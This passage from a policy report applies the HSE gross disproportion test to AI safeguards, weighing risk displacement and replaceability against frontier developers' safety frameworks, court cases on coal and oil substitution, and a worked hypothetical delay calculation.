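| Microsoft | Considers what its model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
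| Amazon | Considers what its model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already created a serious risk, lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would increase it only slightly. OpenAI argued that such a developer would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk. Both reasons amount to claiming that p is close to 1. Williams and colleagues accept that the idea is intuitively reasonable, and add that companies may also worry about falling behind less careful competitors, although none of the frameworks gives this as a reason.

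#### GovAI's objections

To justify lowering its safeguards, a developer would have to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues think developers could easily get each of these wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it would know less about anyone else's. Competitors may exaggerate their models' abilities and keep some of their protections secret. Commercial pressure also gives a company a motive to believe that its rival is less careful.

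Even accurate assessments could weaken standards across the industry, because one careless developer could set the baseline for all the others. Small increases in risk could also add up. If each of the six companies in turn decided that a 5% increase in total risk was too small to matter, the total would rise by 34%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards. They recommend that each company state the maximum risk it will accept, which would make any weakening easier to see.

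Meta's criterion also has a problem when two models are equally dangerous. If either model could enable the same attack, removing one would not prevent it, so neither meets the criterion. Each developer could truthfully claim that its safeguard alone would achieve nothing, even though the two safeguards together would prevent the attack. An analyst should therefore also assess what would happen if both developers adopted safeguards.

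Courts have faced a similar difficulty with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have prevented the disease by protecting the worker, yet some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. A court may therefore reject the displacement argument that a developer relies on in its own risk assessment.

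These objections show why a developer should have to prove that p is high, particularly since the gross disproportion test already puts the burden of proof on the duty holder. They do not justify setting p to zero, because a safeguard achieves less when it blocks information that anyone can already get from an unprotected model.

#### OpenAI's current text

The clause about competitors has been in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism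 of the clause when it was new.

The requirement to remain more protective limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could have weaker safeguards than the other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that had no such rule. OpenAI also does not define what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

Displacement can affect OpenAI's decisions even when the company does not invoke this clause, because its internal safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework is stricter about OpenAI's own activity. It requires safeguards during the development of models with Critical capability, whether or not the company releases them. This is consistent with the low value of p for internal risks.

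OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with the law, uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. It compares the help a model would give a novice with the help available from tools in 2021, so a competitor's careless release in 2026 cannot change the result. This baseline is useful for deciding whether a risk is tolerable, but it cannot provide p, which depends on what attackers could use today. An analyst needs both the baseline and p, because a developer that proves p is close to 1 also shows that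 its safeguard would leave total risk almost as high as before. If that level is intolerable, HSE would not accept a cost-benefit argument.

#### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that governs how it handles catastrophic risks, in February 2026. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

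Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Anthropic concludes that the world could become less safe, which means p could exceed 1. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

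GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason, unrelated to displacement. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced very expensive safeguards or a pause once it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, which gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old policy was presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The old policy's exception for careless competitors, which Anthropic "might" use, was much narrower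 than a policy that makes the company's strictest safeguards depend on other companies from the start.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For some more advanced capabilities, it recommends security strong enough to stop top-tier states from stealing a model, but does not commit to providing that level of security alone. It promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

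The division makes some sense. A filter on Anthropic's model can stop accidents and some misuse even if competitors do nothing. A long pause is more likely to affect the race between developers, so its displacement is harder to predict. But under the same policy, Anthropic's risk reports should explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic counts a competitor's model as a reason pausing would achieve little, it should also count the benefits people would get from that model.

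### Checking both sides for consistency

A developer could argue against any safeguard by assuming that competitors will replace all of the risk but none of the benefit. With p at 1 and r at 0, no safeguard could pass. A safety advocate could assume the reverse, which would leave only the direct cost to weigh against the full averted harm. Either might be right about a particular model, but each needs to explain why dangerous users and ordinary users would respond so differently.

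There are good reasons for r and p to differ. Competitors' filters may stop attackers while letting ordinary customers through, which lowers p. Internal accidents do not move to another company when customers do, which also lowers p. But attackers may use an unfamiliar open-weight model that a hospital would reject, so p can exceed r.

Estimates of benefits and risks must also assume the same release dates for competitors' models. If a developer objects that holding back would delay those models, it would also delay attackers' access to their dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs, which implies that delaying Claude could slow them down. It also argues that if it paused, less careful developers would determine the pace of AI development. Both claims can be true if they concern different competitors, or if Anthropic's early lead would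 disappear during a long pause, but they cannot both apply in full to the same company over the same months.

An analyst can make these assumptions visible by using a single list of substitutes for ordinary users and attackers. The following hypothetical figures are for the three-month delay, and assume that all of the averted harm is misuse:

| Substitute | Ordinary users who switch to it | Value they keep | Attackers who switch to it | Harm they can still cause |
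|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's older model | 50% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Rival's model with strong filters | 30% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Open-weight model | 10% | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| None | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives a replaceability of 0.74 and a risk displacement of 0.45. A reviewer can question individual entries, for example by asking why half of the attackers but only a tenth of ordinary users would move to the open-weight model.

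With a direct cost of £5 million, a gross benefit of £100 million and an averted harm of £5 million, the ratio is 11.3. A developer that counted displacement but ignored replaceability would report 38, while an advocate who counted only replaceability would report 6.2. The consistent figure of 11.3 is slightly above a disproportion factor of 10, but HSE would not find such a small excess compelling, so the developer would still have a weak case for refusing the delay.

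## Deciding what proof of substitution to accept

The figures in the last table, on substitutes for ordinary users and attackers, were hypothetical. In a real dispute, someone has to supply them, and the developer and the reviewer may disagree about whether users could get the same value elsewhere. The gross disproportion test determines which of them has the burden of proof. Court cases about coal and oil show what proof courts have accepted or rejected for claims that another supplier would step in.

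### The developer's burden

A developer that claims gross disproportion has to show that its sacrifice is real. If it counts users' losses, it has to prove V − A, the value users get from the model minus the value they would get from the best substitute. A survey showing that testers like the model is evidence only about V, so the developer must address substitutes even if the reviewer has not mentioned any. HSE expects duty holders to justify the figures when they convert a sacrifice into money.

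The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is poor. In the original three-month delay, delaying was justified only if replaceability (r) was above 0.5. Suppose the best available evidence puts r anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. If the developer has to prove that r is below 0.5, it will fail and must delay. If the reviewer has to prove that r is above 0.5, the reviewer will fail and the developer can go ahead.

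One practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it may be the only party that can run the withheld model. But it can't see how many spare chips a competitor has, or why a hospital refuses to use a particular supplier. A reviewer should ask those organisations directly and not penalise the developer for lacking that information. The developer's claims about users and attackers also have to pass the consistency test for benefits and risks.

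### Testing a range of values

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one or more inputs to see whether the result changes. HSE particularly expects one when a duty holder uses a cost-benefit analysis to show that a further measure is not reasonably practicable. The duty holder should also justify its ranges or show that it chose cautious values. For a developer resisting a safeguard, a cautious value makes the safeguard look better, such as a high r or a low gross benefit.

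HSE's warning that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more matters a great deal here, because a small error in r can cause a large error in the forgone benefit. The loss depends on 1 − r, which changes proportionally more as r approaches 1:

| Estimate of r | Range | Loss as a share of gross benefit | Largest loss ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 60% to 80% | 1.3 |
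| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 40% to 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 10% to 30% | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 5% to 25% | 5 |

Suppose the developer in the three-month case says that r is 0.3. Users would then lose £70 million of the £100 million gross benefit, which is 14 times the £5 million of harm averted. That ratio is only 1.4 times the disproportion factor of 10, so HSE would not find the developer's argument compelling unless the developer had already used the extreme values of its inputs.

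The developer cannot get a margin of three, because that would require a loss of £150 million and the whole gross benefit is only £100 million. It has to rely on cautious inputs instead. If it shows that r is at most 0.4, the gross benefit is at least £100 million and the averted harm is at most £5 million, then the ratio is at least 12 and the developer's argument holds. If the averted harm could be £6 million, the ratio falls to 10 and the developer must delay.

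This rule might make the test impossible to pass if it is applied strictly to AI. Estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by far more than a factor of three, and a developer can't rule out the high ones. To avoid this problem, the reviewer could first settle on a range for the risk, then apply the rule to inputs the developer could have measured, such as r.

### Coal from other mines

In court, supporters of a new mine have argued that stopping it would not reduce emissions because customers would buy their coal elsewhere. In effect, they claim that displacement, p, is close to 1. To test that claim, a court has to ask who else would supply the coal, how much, and at what price, which are much the same questions a reviewer has to ask when estimating r.

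One American example is *WildEarth Guardians; Sierra Club v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a decision by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that produced 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau of Land Management, which approved the leases, accepted that burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. But it concluded that refusing the leases would not appreciably change national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount.

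BLM's evidence was government forecasts that electricity demand would grow and coal would remain the largest source of electricity. BLM also asserted that many mines outside the region could replace the lost production. It did not say how much coal the country had, how quickly other mines could extract it or how much more their coal would cost. In its own documents, BLM described the Wyoming coal as cheaper than its competitors and predicted that any replacement would be more expensive.

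One of BLM's main sources also contradicted it. In a forecast where the delivered price of coal was 52% higher in 2030, the country used 16% less coal. Coal use therefore fell about 0.3% for each 1% increase in price, so other coal would probably have replaced much, but not all, of the lost supply.

The Tenth Circuit ruled that BLM's assumption of perfect substitution was arbitrary and capricious because BLM had no data to support it and because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. Judge Baldock objected to his colleagues' remarks about climate science but agreed with them about the economics. The court required BLM to give a rational explanation, but not to use a particular computer model.

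BLM lost even though the standard of review strongly favoured it and the environmental group WildEarth Guardians had given it no evidence for the opposite view. On appeal, the State of Wyoming tried to fill the gap in BLM's argument by claiming that replacement coal would come from the same region at the same low cost. The judges rejected this because BLM had not said so in its analysis. A party that relies on substitutes should likewise name them in its original assessment, while others can still check them.

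The court ordered BLM to revise its analysis but left the leases in force, partly because companies were already mining three of the four. Norway's Supreme Court went further in a case about environmental impact assessments and invalidated production approvals for three oilfields, according to *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026). A reviewer of an AI model should ask for proof before the release, since customers may already have downloaded the model or started using it by the time anyone finds a mistake.

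The American decision is also more useful for its reasoning than as a guide to current law. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, so a court might now be more lenient towards BLM.

BLM's mistake was mainly about price, where the comparison with AI is weakest. Removing a fifth of a country's coal would make the rest more expensive, but a rival AI company with spare chips can serve extra customers without raising its price. The developer's older model also usually stays on sale, and better models have recently appeared every few weeks. Near-complete substitution is therefore more plausible for some uses of AI than it was for Wyoming's coal, but anyone who relies on that claim still needs data to support it.

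#### Real mines and hypothetical ones

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), the NSW Land and Environment Court considered arguments about substitution. Gloucester Resources wanted to open a mine in New South Wales for coking coal, which is used to make steel. It argued that if the court refused, investors would instead develop mines in countries such as India or Indonesia, which would cause at least as many emissions.

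The company's economist forecast demand for steel but offered no evidence that any particular foreign mine would open. Chief Judge Preston found that it was not certain one would. India had taxed coal and was expanding renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's example by refusing new mines. The company also produced no evidence about prices or other market conditions that would determine whether foreign coal could replace its own.

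The company's second argument was that steelmakers needed its coal. This time, the judge accepted that substitutes existed. The two experts on coal demand disagreed about other things, but they agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet current and likely future demand, even for coal with the same properties. The judge named 13 mines whose coal had high fluidity, the property the company had emphasised. He concluded that the world could go on making steel without the new mine and refused permission.

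The court therefore accepted named, already approved substitutes that matched the product on a relevant measure, and rejected those that might never exist. A reviewer can distinguish in the same way between an AI model on sale today and one that a competitor is only rumoured to be training.

However, the court's reasoning fails the consistency test. The judge relied on the 13 Australian mines to show that customers would lose little, but still credited the refusal with preventing a meaningful amount of emissions. If those mines sold more coal to replace the company's, steelmakers would burn it and most of the emissions would still occur.

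The judge answered the displacement argument partly on principle, holding that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might cause it too. For AI, that principle applies to whether a risk is tolerable, but not to the gross disproportion test, which depends on how much risk the safeguard removes. The judge would have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social impacts alone, so the outcome did not depend on the climate argument.

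The court was also sceptical about the benefits. The company estimated that the state would receive A$63.4 million in royalties, but its economist had assumed higher coal prices than its own coal demand expert had forecast. The economist conceded at the hearing that the expert's forecasts were probably more accurate. The judge found that the royalties would probably be below A$57 million, the bottom of the range calculated by the government's expert. A reviewer of an AI model could similarly compare the developer's claims with its earlier sales forecasts and internal tests. For example, a developer that has told investors its rivals are close behind will struggle to prove that its users have no alternative.

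This judge could examine the benefits in detail because he was making the decision himself. Walker (2019) explains in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* that the case was an appeal on the merits, whereas in many leading climate cases judges only review someone else's decision.

Matching two AI models is harder than matching two kinds of coal, because no single measurement shows whether models are substitutes, as fluidity did for coking coal. The danger from a substitute model also depends partly on its safeguards, whereas a ton of similar coal releases about the same carbon dioxide whichever mine it comes from.

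### Oil from another seller

The substitution argument helped Shell in *Milieudefensie v Shell*. In 2021, a Dutch district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sells, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order, mainly because climate science did not give a specific percentage for judges to impose on one company. The court then considered Shell's argument that the order would not work anyway.

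About two-thirds of the reported emissions from Shell's products came from oil and gas that other companies had produced and Shell resold. The order let Shell choose how to comply, so it could stop reselling some of this fuel. Shell argued that the producers would then sell the same fuel to the same customers through someone else.

Shell's economic expert, Richard Druce, supported this with the example of Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. He found that the bankruptcy affected the oil market for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over Enron's business. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, replied that Shell was much harder to replace because it owned tankers, refineries and storage terminals, and provided finance to other producers. The court was not persuaded, because Shell could sell less fuel and still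 provide those services to whoever took its place.

Milieudefensie's experts cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 times the reduction in American production. In this report's terms, p would be between 0.4 and 0.8, so a large part of the benefit would remain. But the court pointed out that the research was about production across a whole country. The market can more easily absorb a limit on one company's sales, because the fuel already exists and only the seller changes.

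Dutch law requires claimants to have a sufficient interest in what they ask for. The Hague Court of Appeal tested this by comparing the situation with and without the order Milieudefensie sought, and found that the group had not shown emissions would differ. Milieudefensie also argued that the order would make other companies more cautious about investing in fossil fuels, but the court considered this too speculative.

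The Australian judge had been more receptive to the similar idea that other countries might follow Australia's lead. The burden of proof helps explain the difference. Gloucester Resources had to substantiate its claim that other mines would open, whereas Milieudefensie had to show that the order would reduce emissions, so uncertainty about what others would do counted against Gloucester Resources in the first case and Milieudefensie in the second. The gross disproportion test puts the burden on the duty holder, so a developer should not expect Shell's argument to succeed as easily.

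The case is still before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026, according to Milieudefensie (2026). AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell still calls a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the court will decide whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and adequately explained their factual findings.

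The Hague court's reasoning applies poorly to a developer that withholds its own model, because no other seller can offer that model. Competitors have to build something comparable, so withholding the model is closer to a limit on production. The reasoning fits a cloud company that stops selling another developer's model, or that stops hosting an open-weight model other companies also host. Its customers could get an identical product from someone else, and r and p could both be close to 1.

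### What to request from the developer

A reviewer who wants to avoid these problems should ask the developer for:

- the name and version of the best substitute for each main use, including the developer's own older models, or a list of the models it tested if it claims that none will do
- the date on which each group of users could start using the substitute, and the evidence for any date in the future
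- results for the withheld model and the substitute on the same sample of users' real tasks, with the number of attempts, the budget and the failures
- the substitute's price, licence and data rules, and the harmless requests it refuses
- the number of extra users that the supplier could serve, preferably confirmed by the supplier
- records of what users did during past outages and withdrawals
- the lowest and highest plausible values of r, the calculation behind them and the value at which the decision would change

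Outages are worth studying because they affect all users at once, not only those who choose to leave. The developer's records show only who stopped using its model and who came back, but a marketplace or cloud company that sells several models can see where the requests went.

Suppose a model normally receives 1,000 requests an hour through such a marketplace. During an outage, the same customers send 550 extra requests an hour to other models. They hold another 250 until the model returns and never send the remaining 200. At least 55% of the work could therefore move immediately. Customers who waited a few hours might not wait three months, so the share able to switch, s, could be as high as 80% if all of them would eventually use another model.

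If the substitute provides 90% of the value and switching costs 4%, r is between 0.46 and 0.68. In the three-month case, users would lose between £32 million and about £55 million, and the limit is £50 million. The outage alone therefore does not show whether losses would exceed the limit, and the developer has not met its burden of proof. The developer could narrow the range by asking the customers who waited what they would have done during a longer interruption.

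### Grading the evidence

The kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest, but each measures something different:

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Which substitutes to investigate | Whether any of them works |
| Benchmark parity | Similar ability on the tested problems | Whether the substitute suits users' own work, and whether they can get it |
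| Tests on users' tasks | The substitute's quality, q | How many users would switch |
| Observed switching | The share who switch, s, and where they go | How much value they keep |
| Measured output | How much work people complete with the substitute | Anything the measure omits, such as time or quality |

BLM's claim was an assertion, even though it appeared in a long official document. The fluidity figures in the Australian case were closer to benchmark parity, and the agreement of two experts strengthened them. Druce's study of Enron was evidence of switching, but it came from a different company's customers.

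Highly graded evidence is not enough if it comes from the wrong users. Hua's study of the Fable 5 withdrawal measured programmers' output, so it is not evidence about biologists. For a drug company, a good test on its own molecules would be more useful. The evidence also has to be recent, because a new model can make a six-month-old comparison worthless. If a developer extends a delay, the reviewer should ask for new estimates.

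Sometimes a developer will prove a serious loss for only one group of users. The reviewer should first consider whether that group could have access during the delay, and then decide whether the loss excuses the developer from the whole safeguard.

HSE expects more rigour where the risk is higher or an accident could kill many people, so the required grade of evidence should rise with the danger. Benchmark parity and a list of available models may be enough to reject a claim that a two-week delay would cause users large financial losses. A developer that wants to avoid a safeguard against mass-casualty attacks should provide at least tests on users' tasks, and preferably measured output.

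If nobody outside the company has used a model, there is no data on users' switching or output. The developer could still run a randomised trial like Merali's, in which vetted testers do the same jobs with either the new model or the best substitute. If the safeguard is a delay for safety testing, the developer could run this trial during the delay, provided it is safe to give the testers access.

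## A worked calculation

This section applies these steps to a new hypothetical case, from the developer's first claim to the paragraph an assessor would put on file. The figures are illustrative and should not be used in a real assessment.

A developer is considering delaying a new model by three months for safety work that would cost £50 million. The developer says users would also lose benefits worth £300 million a month, or £900 million in all. The delay would lower the chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which is worth £100 million. The disproportion factor is 5.

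The pipeline association UKOPA puts the value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million. At that rate, a £1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to 400,000 deaths, and the delay prevents 40 deaths on average.

### What users would really lose

The assessor splits the claimed benefits by type of use and estimates replaceability (r) for each:

| Use | Claimed benefit per month | r | Forgone benefit per month | Forgone benefit over three months |
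|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and office work | £200 million | 0.9 | £20 million | £60 million |
| Biological research | £60 million | 0.6 | £24 million | £72 million |
| Cyber defence | £40 million | 0.3 | £28 million | £84 million |
| Total | £300 million | 0.76 | £72 million | £216 million |

The developer's £900 million claim is more than four times what users would lose. Cyber defence is the smallest part of the claim but accounts for the largest loss, because defenders have the worst substitutes.

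Weighted by value, overall replaceability is 0.76. A simple average of the three figures would be 0.6, which would put the loss at £360 million.

### The results

The assessor adds the £50 million direct cost to users' losses and divides the total by the harm averted after risk displacement (p).

| Case | Sacrifice | Harm averted | Ratio | Result with a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring substitutes | £950 million | £100 million | 9.5 | May refuse |
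| Delay alone, p = 0.2 | £266 million | £80 million | 3.3 | Must delay |
| Delay alone, p = 0.6 | £266 million | £40 million | 6.7 | May refuse |
| All leading developers delay, p = 0 | £590 million | £100 million | 5.9 | May refuse |
| Duty-holder account, p = 0 | £170 million | £100 million | 1.7 | Must delay |
| Early access for defenders, p = 0.2 | £182 million | £80 million | 2.3 | Must delay |
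| Early access for defenders, p = 0.6 | £182 million | £40 million | 4.6 | Must delay |

#### One developer delays alone

The ratio of 9.5 assumes a replaceability of zero, meaning that neither users nor attackers have an alternative. This is the least cautious value the developer could have chosen, so with HSE's margin of three, the ratio would have to be above 15 to make a compelling case for refusing. The ratio is nearly twice the disproportion factor, but it falls short of that threshold.

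Once the assessor counts substitutes on both sides, the result depends on displacement. At a displacement of 0.2, the sacrifice is 3.3 times the harm averted, and the developer must delay. With the simple average of 0.6 for replaceability, the ratio would have been 5.1 and the developer could have refused. At a displacement of 0.6, the delay averts half as much harm as at 0.2, so the ratio doubles to 6.7 and the developer may refuse, though again not by a compelling margin.

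The result changes at the switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) finds switching values either by trial and error in a spreadsheet or by solving an equation. In its example, a project with an initial cost of £2 million would stop being worthwhile if that cost reached about £2.58 million. For the delay, the assessor sets the ratio equal to the disproportion factor:

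266 ÷ (100 × (1 − p)) = 5

p = 1 − (266 ÷ 500) = 0.47

The developer must delay if displacement is below about 0.47. The starting values given earlier for misuse are below this threshold if attackers have only weaker or well-protected substitutes, and above it if they have an equally capable and poorly protected one. The assessor should therefore find out whether such a model will be available during the three months. If the answer is clear, the assessor doesn't need a precise estimate of displacement.

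#### All leading developers delay

If all leading developers delay together, users lose the best substitutes and average replaceability falls to 0.4. This average could result from replaceability of 0.5 for coding and office work, 0.3 for biological research and 0.05 for cyber defence. The largest loss, £100 million a month, would then be in coding and office work, because users would have to rely on older models.

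The joint delay also removes the competing models that would have brought back some of the risk. If displacement is set to zero, this developer's ratio is 5.9. That assumption is optimistic, since smaller developers and open-weight models could still cause some of the harm. Compared with acting alone, the joint delay strengthens the developer's case for refusing if displacement would have been 0.2, but weakens it if displacement would have been above about 0.55, because the extra risk reduction then outweighs users' extra losses.

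The ratio of 5.9 is close to the factor of 5. In a similar UKOPA example, protective slabs over a pipeline have a ratio of 10.1 against a factor of 10. UKOPA calls that result borderline and tells the operator to check that all the assumptions are adequate and to err on the side of safety. In the AI case, raising average replaceability from 0.4 to 0.5 would be enough to require the delay.

The assessor also has to test the group as a whole. If three developers had identical costs, benefits and risks, the group's ratio would still be 5.9. But if the other two developers' models posed no catastrophic risk, the group would sacrifice £1,770 million to avert the same £100 million of harm. The ratio would be 17.7, more than three times the disproportion factor, which is a strong argument against delaying those two models.

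#### The duty-holder account

On the duty-holder account, the assessor counts the developer's losses but not users'. Suppose the developer would lose £120 million of profit, after subtracting the computing costs it saves. Adding the direct cost of £50 million brings its sacrifice to £170 million.

This calculation probably excludes displacement too. When a measure transfers risk to other people, HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors to count the added risk only as far as the duty holder controls it, and a developer does not control what a competitor sells. The ratio is therefore 1.7, and the developer must delay. HSE also suggests that a measure with a ratio of 2 or less may be compulsory even when the risk is almost broadly acceptable, so disputing the disproportion factor would probably not help the developer.

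Even with a displacement of 0.6, the ratio would be only 4.3. With no displacement, the developer would have to lose more than £450 million of profit to be excused. If the £120 million were delayed by a year rather than lost, the developer could count only the lost interest, about £4 million, and the ratio would fall to about 0.5.

At a displacement of 0.6, the developer is excused under the society-wide account but not under the duty-holder account. Because the choice of account can change the result, the assessor should make it before seeing the results.

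### Early access for cyber defenders

The developer could give the model to vetted cyber defenders during the three months instead of withholding it from everyone. If vetting reached all of them, the £84 million loss for cyber defence would disappear. Users would then lose £132 million, and the total sacrifice would be £182 million.

Exempting the defenders from the delay matters most at a displacement of 0.6, where it lowers the ratio from 6.7 to 4.6. At that displacement, the developer could refuse a delay that applies to everyone, but it must delay if the defenders are exempt. The exemption raises the switching value for displacement from 0.47 to 0.64.

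At a displacement of 0.6, the programme would need to cover about 79% of the value defenders would lose to have this effect. If it covered only half, the ratio would be 5.6 and the developer could still refuse. Vetting also costs money, and someone with access might misuse the model or let it leak. With full coverage, the developer would still have to delay if vetting cost up to £18 million, or if early access reduced the averted harm by up to 9%, but not if both reached those limits.

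At a displacement of 0.2, the developer must delay whether or not defenders have access. HSE does not accept a cheaper, less protective option when the safer one is reasonably practicable, so the assessor has to test the exclusion of defenders separately. Exclusion costs defenders £84 million, so with a factor of 5, the developer must exclude them only if doing so averts at least £16.8 million of additional harm.

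Developers have used arrangements like this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI initially planned to let only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and to give more defenders access later.

According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol days after it announced Astra's delay. In the calculation, this would give defenders a better substitute for the withheld model. If it raised the replaceability of their benefits from 0.3 to 0.7, their loss would fall from £84 million to £36 million. At a displacement of 0.6, the ratio would be 5.5, so the developer could still refuse the delay.

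The £40 million a month claimed for cyber defence may also be too high, because finding a vulnerability helps only when someone fixes it. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If defenders in the hypothetical case could use only half of what the model found during the delay, they would lose £42 million instead of £84 million.

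### Varying the inputs

The next table varies replaceability, the catastrophe estimate and the disproportion factor. It assumes that only one developer delays, that displacement is 0.2 and that no defenders have early access.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | r | Ratio | Factor of 2 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Must delay | Must delay | Must delay |
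| 1 in 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.3 | Must delay | Must delay | Must delay |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Must delay | Must delay | Must delay |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 7.4 | May refuse | May refuse | Must delay |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.76 | 3.3 | May refuse | Must delay | Must delay |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Must delay | Must delay | Must delay |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 74 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |
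| 1 in 100,000 | 0.76 | 33 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 18 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

The result depends mainly on how much the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000, the developer must delay, whatever the values of replaceability and the disproportion factor. The developer may always refuse if the reduction is only 1 in 100,000. The other two inputs affect the result only when the reduction is between those two figures.

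#### The catastrophe estimate

With a factor of 5 and a replaceability of 0.76, the decision changes when the reduction is about 1 in 15,000. An error of a third in the original estimate could therefore reverse it, and HSE warns that estimates of how often major accidents will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities. At £2.5 million per death, the increase amounts to £3 billion of expected harm a year, or £750 million over three months. The hypothetical delay would have to remove about 13% of that extra risk to avert £100 million of expected harm.

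*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year by helping lone attackers start epidemics. At the same value per death, three months of that risk amounts to an expected loss of £7.5 billion, ten times the first estimate. The delay would then have to remove only 1.3% of that risk. Both estimates depend on AI reaching particular capabilities, and neither measures what one developer's delay would achieve.

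The severity of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the catastrophe killed everyone in the United Kingdom, about 69 million people, the harm would be about £170 trillion. Reducing its probability by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about £17 billion. Even if users had no substitutes, the £950 million sacrifice would be about a twentieth of that.

#### The disproportion factor

A factor of 5 is fairly generous to the developer. HSE's inspectors use at least 1 or 2 when a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 when it is close to intolerable. HSE also records starting points from the nuclear industry of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines unless a company has already set its own value, and reports that Ireland requires robust justification for anything lower.

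With a factor of 10, the developer would have to delay in every case in the results table, including the one that ignores substitutes. Replaceability would then affect the decision only if another input also changed. A developer that wants to use a factor of 5 for a catastrophic risk should therefore have to justify that factor before arguing about substitutes.

#### Replaceability

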